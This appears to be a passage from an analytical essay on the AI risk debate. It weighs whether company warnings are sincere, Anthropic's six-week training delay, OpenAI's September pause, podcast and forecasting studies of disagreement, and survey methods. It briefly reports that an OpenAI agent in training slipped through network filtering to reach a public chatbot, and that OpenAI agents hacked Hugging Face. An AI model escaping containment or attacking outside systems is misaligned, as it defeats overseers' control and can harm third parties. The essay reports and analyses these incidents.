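Critics of AI companies suspect that talk of extinction is good for business, and Bristow and colleagues list several ways it could be. It makes the product sound powerful, which helps with publicity, recruitment and investment. It gives executives influence over regulation, and may lead to burdensome rules that hold back smaller competitors. It can also shift regulators' attention from copyright and surveillance to distant dangers. Academics and charities that talk about extinction in good faith may therefore help the companies without meaning to.

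A company has to weigh these possible benefits against the drawbacks. Warning that a product might kill everyone rarely helps to sell it. Anthropic's warnings have also given its opponents material for protests outside its offices and for bills that would restrict what it builds. It is hard to say whether the company gains overall.

Accelerationists face a simpler version of the charge. Jensen Huang's company will probably sell fewer chips if governments slow AI down. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) complains that the industry's accelerationists "rarely acknowledge" how neatly their principles match their material interests. Andreessen's position is more complicated because he is an investor in OpenAI, one of the large companies that, by his own theory, would profit from strict rules. As a venture capitalist, he also backs start-ups that such rules might hurt, so even a purely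 selfish investor in his position would have to work out which side to take.

Safety groups and present-harm critics need money too. They depend on donors and grants, some sell books, and their work gets more attention when the public is worried. Bristow and colleagues point out that news organisations benefit from alarming stories. Vox's article comparing Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed financial links to both companies. A foundation whose main funder invested early in Anthropic helps pay for part of Vox's journalism, and Vox's parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

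If nearly everyone in the debate has an interest, having one can't distinguish a camp. But those interests differ enormously in size, and a founder with billions of dollars at stake deserves more scrutiny than a researcher on a one-year grant.

The accusation can also fit almost anything a person does. Accusers can call Amodei's warnings about AI advertising, but they could also have said he was protecting sales if he had reassured people. Andreessen asks people who fear extinction what would falsify their hypothesis. It is just as good to ask accusers what the person would have said or done differently if they were sincere.

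### Interest, influence and insincerity

People who call someone a profiteer tend to treat three claims as one: that the person stands to gain, that the prospect of gain has affected their views, and that they don't believe what they say. Financial disclosures can often show whether the person stands to gain. It is harder to establish whether this has affected their views, because that depends on what they would have thought otherwise. The best evidence that they are insincere is usually private messages or conduct that makes no sense if they believe what they say.

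Someone can be influenced and still be sincere. Yoshua Bengio's love of his work, which had little to do with money, affected his judgement of AI's risks without his having to lie.

There is some evidence that people at AI companies understate the danger of AI in public, although they are usually accused of exaggerating it. Jacob Coxon says that senior figures express more fear in private than to the press.

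Timing can help show whether an interest produced a belief. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. His shares can't have caused a belief he held before he owned them, though they could make it harder to give up and could affect what he concludes from it. The conclusion that a careful company should build dangerous AI first deserves more suspicion than the belief itself, because it requires a company like Anthropic to exist.

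Comparing the views of AI shareholders with everyone else's would not be enough to show financial influence. People who expect AI to become very powerful are more likely to join AI companies and buy their shares, so their beliefs may explain their investments. Researchers would learn more by following the same people over time, for example by comparing what employees predicted before and after they sold their shares. Even then, some employees might have sold because they had changed their minds.

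A profit motive does not make a claim false. If a tobacco company had warned that its rival's cigarettes caused cancer, it would have been right. Readers can check an argument without considering who made it, but they have to take an executive's word that an unreleased model is alarming. The executive's statement is weaker evidence if they would have said the same thing about a model that didn't alarm them.

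Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an unreleased model is dangerous. A disinterested tester would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% if it were not. The tester's alarm should raise the reader's estimate to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. An executive who likes to advertise the model's power might raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 80% if it were not. The executive's alarm should raise the estimate only to about 11%.

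If an executive would give the warning whether or not it was true, the warning isn't evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 10%. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI must be safe because the people warning about it are making money. By the same reasoning, a warning deserves extra weight when the speaker gives something up to make it, as Coxon did when he left before his shares vested.

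### Anthropic's six-week delay

When AI builders warn of catastrophe, Andreessen advises us to "watch their actions, not their words". An action is good evidence of sincerity if a sincere person would be much more likely to take it than a pretender. Making a sacrifice can be good evidence because it deters pretenders, but only if they would lose more by it than they would gain from looking sincere.

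On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was also prepared to extend the delay if necessary.

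The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the delay would make little difference to the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can use the resulting progress when pretraining starts.

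Lifland was more impressed by another promise in the same essay. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. If the company did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the group's model suggests that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks.

The estimate of two to three days measures the benefit to the world, but the test of sincerity depends on the cost to Anthropic. If the next model reaches customers six weeks late, Anthropic loses six weeks of sales from it, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But continued research may let the company make up some of the time before the launch, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it has given up.

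RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, offered a reading in which Anthropic's motives are sincere. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would leave the work to the rival and make the world more dangerous. If a short delay raised Anthropic's own chance of success to 81% but created a 5% chance that the rival got there first, the overall chance would be 0.95 × 81% + 0.05 × 60%, or almost exactly the 80% it was without the delay. A sincere company might therefore slow down only a little and ask governments to slow everyone.

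The reasoning is sound if the 20-point gap is real. But self-interest could distort a company's belief that it is much safer than its rivals, and executives at several companies may each believe this about their own company.

Another commenter, Archimedes, gave the less flattering explanation that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. The timing was also convenient, because Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, its shares had recently dipped below their initial price, and Congress was considering new AI laws. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

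An 8% rise adds roughly $100 billion to the value of a company worth about $1.3 trillion. One morning's trading is not evidence of why Amodei acted, and investors may have been responding to something else. But it does show a weakness in the test, because an apparent sacrifice may not be one if investors reward it.

A third commenter replied to Archimedes that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone at Anthropic would probably expose it. That is a good reason to doubt that Amodei invented the delay, but the delay could have been real and still done the company little harm.

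The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. This is a strong objection to the policy, but it gives little reason to doubt Amodei's sincerity, since a driver can honestly believe that 85 is slow enough.

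Anthropic's earlier conduct provides mixed evidence. Vox recounts that Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by blacklisting Anthropic, which barred other government contractors from doing business with it. The refusal was a clearer sacrifice than a six-week delay, but it is evidence of what Amodei thinks about surveillance and weapons, not about extinction. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded its capacity to understand and control them. It blamed competition and the lack of regulation.

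In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that in other cases circumstances force the company to act as it does, in ways outsiders may not notice.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's pause followed an incident, so its motive is harder to infer. On 20 September 2026, one of its agents was training on a search task and should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed this couldn't happen. The company stopped the training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the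 repair and tested the system further. It announced this wider pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

One reason to think OpenAI was sincere is that it did far more than repair the gap. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that the company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. OpenAI still halted work on its best models, told the public what had gone wrong and decided not to restart the affected run. Sam Altman had already said, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

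A selfish company might also have paused. After the attack on Hugging Face, another escape could have brought lawsuits and much stricter regulation. A chemical company will shut down a leaking plant even if it has no interest in saving humanity. The pause also left OpenAI's main sources of revenue running, since ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers stayed available. The pause is reasonable evidence that OpenAI takes containment seriously, but weak evidence about whether its leaders fear extinction.

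| | Anthropic's delay | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None, according to Amodei | An agent reached the public internet |
| What stopped | Pretraining of the next model | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| What continued | Other research and products | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
| Length | At least six weeks | At least six days (announced on 25 September, ended on 1 October) |
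| What would help to reveal the motive | Whether pretraining would otherwise have begun in November | Whether OpenAI would have stopped so much work without the July attack |

Both companies chose when to slow down and for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already objected to this after earlier slowdowns, when he told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies. His concern was safety, but advance rules would also make a company's sincerity easier to judge, because a company that had committed to stop whenever a model crossed some threshold couldn't wait until stopping would do little harm to its business.

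### What companies ask lawmakers for

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics quickly called the statement regulatory capture and virtue signalling, and asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

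The signatories' answer is competition, which works here as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by refusing to cooperate even though both would prefer that everyone cooperated. Suppose two companies score outcomes from 1 to 4. Racing while the other slows is worth 4, slowing together is worth 3, racing together is worth 2, and slowing alone is worth 1. Each company scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. A binding rule would help them both, so an executive can keep racing and still sincerely want a law against it.

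An insincere executive could make the same request, because an executive gives up very little by asking for a law that may never pass. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about technology and society, suspected insincerity when Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

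Lobbying records are of limited help. American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they took, so a large total could come from a company that wants strict rules or from one that wants none. The wording a company supports is more informative, as Yandle's theory suggests. Anthropic helped write AI safety laws in New York and California, and Amodei's November essay set out what he wanted from Congress.

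Some of Amodei's proposals look like those of a "bootlegger", Yandle's term for someone who supports a regulation because they profit from it. Amodei wants the law to make every leading company give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic already does this, and Yandle warned that companies like rules requiring a technology they already use. But a sincere company would probably also adopt a practice before recommending it.

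Amodei's proposed speed limit is more ambiguous. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The leader would have to wait first, which could give its rivals time to catch up. But if everyone waited equally long, the companies might stay in the same order, which would suit whoever was ahead.

On liability, Amodei asks for nearly the opposite of what a bootlegger would want. He would let states pass stronger laws in most areas and let people keep suing AI companies that fail to take reasonable care. Yandle thought industries preferred uniform federal rules to the courts, because judges were unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. Yet the draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in October struck critics as weak. Amodei may have changed his mind in the intervening weeks, or he may be asking for more in public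 than his company would accept in negotiations.

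## What the camps disagree about

People in the AI debate would disagree even if they were all sincere, and more information would settle only some of their disagreements. New employment figures may change the mind of someone who expects AI to take jobs slowly. But a person who thinks a chatbot can't be a friend will probably still think so, however many lonely people say that one helped them.

In *Why They Disagree*, which they revised in September 2026, the business-school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong divide the premises of an argument into five kinds. A disagreement over each kind needs a different remedy:

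- A factual premise is about how things are or were, such as whether chatbots already help people make biological weapons. Collecting data can settle it.
- A forecast is about what will happen, such as whether superintelligence will emerge gradually. Only time can settle it fully, but early signs help.
- A causal premise links one thing to another. An example is the idea that well-behaved AI systems would keep a rogue one in check. Researchers can test some of these links.
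- A definitional premise is about what a word covers, such as whether talking to a machine counts as companionship. The two sides can translate for each other, so that they at least notice when they mean different things.
- An evaluative premise is about what is good or bad. Data can't settle it, so people have to bargain, or appeal to values that their opponents already hold.

### Arguments from 493 podcast episodes

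The three researchers studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show that has featured many leading figures in AI. They used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except two that were unavailable. Most interviews last two or three hours, which gives guests time to explain their reasons.

Language models did most of the analysis. They summarised what each guest had said about AI's effects, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, about three-quarters of which depended on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated more than 90% of their facts but left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, perhaps because they thought those were obvious.

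The models next labelled each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic about a particular risk. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same subject, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a root disagreement if it did not depend on any other, and a derivative one if settling its root would remove it.

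On existential risk, 82.0% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The figure was 36.9% for jobs and 25.7% for AI's effect on human relationships, a debate largely about artificial companions.

Podcast guests mention facts more than anything else, so chance alone would produce many factual disagreements. To allow for this, the researchers compared each kind's share of the root disagreements with its share of the premises. The table gives the share of premises in brackets.

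| Kind of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% of all disagreements (25.6%) |

On existential risk, the two sides disputed facts roughly half as often as expected from the number of factual premises, and they also disputed values less often than expected. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts.

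The most prominent causal story among pessimists, which twelve speakers relied on, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. That is not an accelerationist's argument, so the study's "optimists" include people from at least two camps.

### Yann LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy

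LeCun argued on the podcast that superintelligence won't arrive in a single event. He expects engineers to build systems as smart as a cat first, then smarter ones, and to add guardrails at each stage. Engineers made turbojets safe in much the same way, he argued, by refining designs over decades without first having a general theory of safety. If some AI systems go rogue, he thinks people can use better-behaved ones against them. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks spam.

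Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compared controlling superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. In his view, developers would have to write the most complex software in history without a single bug and keep it that way for a century or more. Mathematical checks can approach certainty but never reach it, and a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where nobody was checking. He said engineers can usually recover from a cybersecurity mistake but would get no second chance with an existential risk.

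The language models found seven disagreements between the two men, three of them roots:

- Will AI's abilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? This is a forecast, and the other four disagreements depend on it.
- Can good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? This is causal.
- Does the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technologies apply when there is no second chance? The models classed this as factual.

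The researchers conclude that LeCun and Yampolskiy don't disagree about values, because both consider human extinction unacceptable. They describe the three roots of the disagreement as specific questions that people can investigate.

Dividing the disagreement into these roots is much clearer than a general argument about optimism, but the classification is questionable. The second and third roots both contrast a statement by LeCun with the same premise, that there is no second chance, so they may be one disagreement. The first contrasts LeCun's forecast of gradual progress with Yampolskiy's forecast that systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, but these could both be true.

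Yampolskiy and LeCun may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee permanent control, while LeCun says the risks are manageable. Both statements could be true, since nobody can guarantee that a turbojet will never fail, yet engineers manage that risk. People who agree that extinction would be terrible could still disagree about whether a small remaining chance of it is tolerable, because that is a question of values.

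### Jobs and companionship

Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Altman also expects it to improve other jobs and create new ones, and thinks society will end up richer. Dalio thinks automation is good on average but wants governments to treat the displacement of workers as an emergency. At root, they disagree about two causal questions, whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help. Good economic data could help answer these. It could not help with their other two root disagreements, which are about whether the change is worth the instability and what society owes the people it harms.

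Optimists about jobs rely on history. Automation has repeatedly moved people into other work as new occupations replaced old ones. Pessimists reply that earlier machines didn't do people's thinking for them, so the pattern may not hold this time.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested how much of this dispute is about the speed of AI progress. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and highly accurate forecasters what would happen to the American economy if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, not of how soon it would arrive. Experts could therefore see AI improve rapidly and still disagree about its effects on work. This finding is compatible with the podcast study, because a guest who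 predicts mass unemployment is making a forecast about jobs, not necessarily about AI's abilities.

In the debate over AI companionship, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversations with AI can measurably reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said the growth of AI in relationships concerned him because real human interaction is preferable. He didn't dispute Kuyda's measurements, so a larger study of loneliness probably wouldn't change his mind.

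Most optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about companionship don't contradict each other. Someone can believe both that chatbots comfort isolated people and that they draw others away from their friends. Values and definitions came up more in this debate than their share of premises would predict, but with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, the difference could be due to chance.

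### What the podcast study can miss

Fridman chooses his guests, and many of them talk mainly about science and technology. A podcast that interviewed more labour organisers or philosophers might have produced more arguments about values. The study also covers only the reasons people give, so if a guest's real motive was money or loyalty, the models would have analysed the stated reasons instead.

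Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 summaries. In the first check, in November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026 the system had improved, and both students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But the second check used the same summaries, so it didn't test the system on new material. The students also didn't check the later step, in which the models classified each disagreement as causal, factual or evaluative. The percentages in the table depend on that step.

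The method has difficulty with disagreements about priorities. The economist Paul Krugman said that current automation was no different in kind from earlier waves. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job loss. The models classified these conclusions as incompatible but identified no clashing premises, because Krugman was talking about jobs and Ng about what deserves attention. Like Ng, critics who put present harms first often disagree with people who fear extinction about what deserves attention, so the study may understate how much the camps disagree about values.

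It also shows why a single label for a person can mislead. The roboticist Sergey Levine said the present danger was less that AI systems were too capable than that they were unreliable and people might misuse them. The models labelled that one conclusion optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability. Of the 1,047 conclusions that covered more than one topic, 174 had mixed labels like these.

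### Eight weeks of argument

Most of the podcast guests never debated each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about existential risk and paid them to debate it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They call the method adversarial collaboration because opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

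Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar experts who were concerned about the risk. The two groups held video calls, debated on an online forum and summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

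The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Billions of people living under the permanent control of machines would not have counted.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debates explained little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

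The medians don't show how much estimates varied within the groups. By the end, the concerned participants' estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, while the highest among the sceptics was 2%. The least worried member of the concerned group was therefore much closer to the most worried sceptic than to some members of their own group.

Participants also searched for cruxes, which are points of disagreement that would change a person's conclusion if settled. They wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030, and worked with the organisers to come up with about 250 ideas. The organisers collected quick forecasts on 33 of these and more careful ones on four.

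A useful crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe. There is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to the original figure (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%).

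The same arithmetic limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already averages out to 0.1%. A sceptic can still say that a very surprising event would be alarming.

The best question for bringing concerned participants and sceptics closer together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The questions that mattered most to concerned participants were about alignment research, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power, so research that changed one side's mind could easily fail to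 change the other's.

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. Their estimates of the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

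Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for others, as it did for many large mammals when humans arrived. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory, because people who expect a break with the past need to argue why it will happen, while those who expect continuity can point to history. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

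*Why They Disagree* cites the project as independent support for the view that disagreements about causes and forecasts matter more than moral ones in this debate. That is only partly right, because a disagreement about how far to trust a theoretical argument is about neither causes nor forecasts, and the podcast study has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The project also had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, paid for the project and recommended some of the concerned experts.

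### Whether philosophy fills the gap

A rival explanation is that evidence can't settle these disputes. Nobody has seen superintelligence, a fully automated economy or a machine that most people accept is conscious. Cosmos Institute argues that people therefore fall back on philosophy, political intuition and sometimes tribal identity. It identifies five underlying disagreements:

- Does consciousness depend on what a system does, or does it require something like a living body?
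- Should society write rules before harms appear, or learn from harms as they happen?
- Does an AI trained on human writing absorb human values, or can a highly intelligent system have any goal at all?
- Can language models produce new explanations, or do they only recombine what people already know?
- Will AI complement workers or replace them?

Evidence helps answer some of these questions much more than others. The last question is largely about causes. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people will keep working even if AI is better at everything, because chips, energy and land are limited, so it will make sense to save AI for the tasks where its advantage is greatest. His argument would be weaker if computing became so cheap that companies no longer had to choose which tasks to give AI.

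The question about new explanations can also be partly tested. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks language models are a step towards AGI but that making them larger won't be enough, because predicting text doesn't teach a system why actions have the effects they do. He would have reason to reconsider if larger models, built in much the same way, reliably explained causes in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can also test whether a model keeps to human values despite a strong incentive to abandon them.

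The dispute over consciousness is harder to settle because the two sides don't agree on what would count as evidence. A system with memory, attention and a representation of its own states might persuade someone who thinks consciousness depends on function. Anil Seth could reply that it still had no life to maintain and nothing at stake. The question of when to write rules depends partly on whether it would be worse to write them too early or too late, so data alone can't settle it.

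The essay is therefore most persuasive about the period before decisive evidence arrives. The adversarial collaboration supports it here, since the two groups shared much of the same evidence but gave it very different weight. The sceptics' philosophy affected how much evidence they wanted, but they also said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds.

Cosmos Institute adds that people's answers tend to go together. For example, people who want early rules often also believe that intelligence and values are independent. It suggests that a shared temperament explains these patterns, but it offers no data and accepts that a person could hold any combination of views.

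### The main cruxes and the evidence of 2026

| Crux | Main kind | What might worry people more | What might reassure people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will AI surpass people? | Forecast | AI completes long research projects unaided | Progress stalls for years despite heavy investment |
| Will capable AI pursue harmful goals? | Causal | A model resists shutdown or spreads outside its developer's control | Far more capable models behave well even when they think nobody is watching |
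| Can people recover from a serious failure? | Causal | A failure that its developer can't contain | People keep catching and repairing failures as models improve |
| Will society respond in time? | Forecast | Companies and governments ignore clear warnings | Governments enforce effective limits |
| How much would delay cost? | Forecast and causal | AI's benefits prove small or slow to arrive | AI quickly produces major cures |
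| Which risks are acceptable, and which harms come first? | Evaluative | No finding would be enough | No finding would be enough |

The evidence on speed has favoured people who expected rapid progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

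The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel, described in its *Introducing LEAP* as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was still 2050.

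These results should shift the views of people who think powerful AI is very far away. They give accelerationists no particular reason to worry, because accelerationists expected fast progress. But they are relevant to the dispute in the 2023 project. The main reasons Rosenberg and colleagues give for the gap between the two groups include different expectations about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field.

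Speed also matters to the experts on the new panel. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. When no pace was specified, the estimate was 5%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also reports a median forecast of 12.3% from four leading AI models. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, but success on questions with known answers is limited evidence of accuracy about 2100.

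The year's most relevant evidence on harmful goals is the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack and the September escape. Sceptics asked for this kind of real demonstration in 2023. It should worry anyone who thought AI would pursue only aims its makers had approved. People who already expected such behaviour should change their views less. The evidence doesn't fully settle the METR crux, which also requires that AI be able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

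The same incidents are some evidence that people can recover from failures, since OpenAI quickly detected the September escape and stopped the training run. LeCun could cite that as an example of learning by repair. Yampolskiy could answer that a more capable system might not be caught. Recoveries from small failures would reassure him only if they continued as systems became much better at hiding their actions.

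The panel expects larger tests of this crux. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and its median superforecaster gave 70%. Some forecasters thought such events would serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. This makes the next crux, whether society will respond in time, especially important.

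Experts and superforecasters surveyed gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order doesn't count towards the forecast because it was an export control on models that were already available. It does show that a government can act quickly against a leading model, which should slightly reassure people who doubted that. An accelerationist might instead find it more worrying, because they could see it as officials holding back useful technology.

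Delay matters most to accelerationists, whose case depends on large benefits arriving soon. Economists expected annual growth of about 3.5% in the scenario of rapid AI progress that Karger and colleagues described, well above the long-run official forecast of 1.7% but far below the 20–30% predicted by some models of a fully automated economy. If the economists are right, a year's delay would sacrifice much less output than accelerationists suppose. Lost medical advances could still be a strong reason to hurry, but even Dario Amodei, who expects AI to speed up science greatly, expects the physical world to limit the pace of discovery.

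Some disagreements about priorities are partly factual. For instance, researchers could measure whether attention to extinction reduces attention to biased software. If it didn't, present-harm critics would have one less reason to object to it, though they could still think that people who are suffering now should come first.

People can also agree about policy without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

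## Does the public fall into camps?

Most people have never argued publicly about AI, so researchers look for camps by surveying thousands of people and finding which answers tend to go together. Several teams have sorted the American public into types this way, with names such as "Extreme Alarm" and "the tepid". But this method can produce types even from a population that has none.

### How latent class analysis works

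The method, latent class analysis, assumes that a population contains a few hidden groups, or latent classes, whose members tend to answer alike. Researchers can't observe who belongs to which class, so they use the answers to estimate each class's size and how its members usually respond.

Suppose researchers ask people in a survey whether they worry about AI taking jobs, misusing personal data and spreading false information. Half the population belongs to a worried class, whose members answer yes to each question with probability 0.8. The other half belongs to a relaxed class, whose members answer yes with probability 0.2. The probability of answering yes, yes, no is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a worried person and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for a relaxed one. Since the classes are equally large, someone who gives these answers belongs to the worried class with probability 0.128 / (0.128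 + 0.032) = 0.80.

If the classes differ in size, each has to count in proportion to its share of the population. The general formula for the probability of a pattern of answers to J questions is:

P(pattern) = Σₖ πₖ × P(answer 1 | class k) × P(answer 2 | class k) × … × P(answer J | class k)

Here πₖ is the share of the population in class k, and Σₖ means adding up the results for all classes. In the example, the sum is 0.5 × 0.128 + 0.5 × 0.032 = 0.08, so 8% of people would answer yes, yes, no.

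In a real survey, researchers know how many people gave each pattern of answers, but not the class shares or the probabilities. A computer starts with random guesses at these, uses them to estimate how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, and uses those estimates to improve the guesses. It repeats this until the fit stops improving. Researchers have to choose the number of classes themselves, so they usually try several and compare the results.

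Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if answers are independent within a class, an assumption called local independence. In the example's whole population, someone who worries about jobs has a 68% chance of worrying about personal data, compared with 50% for people in general. The chance is 80% for anyone in the worried class, whether or not they worry about jobs. Under this assumption, class membership is the only reason the answers are correlated.

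### How a smooth scale can look like types

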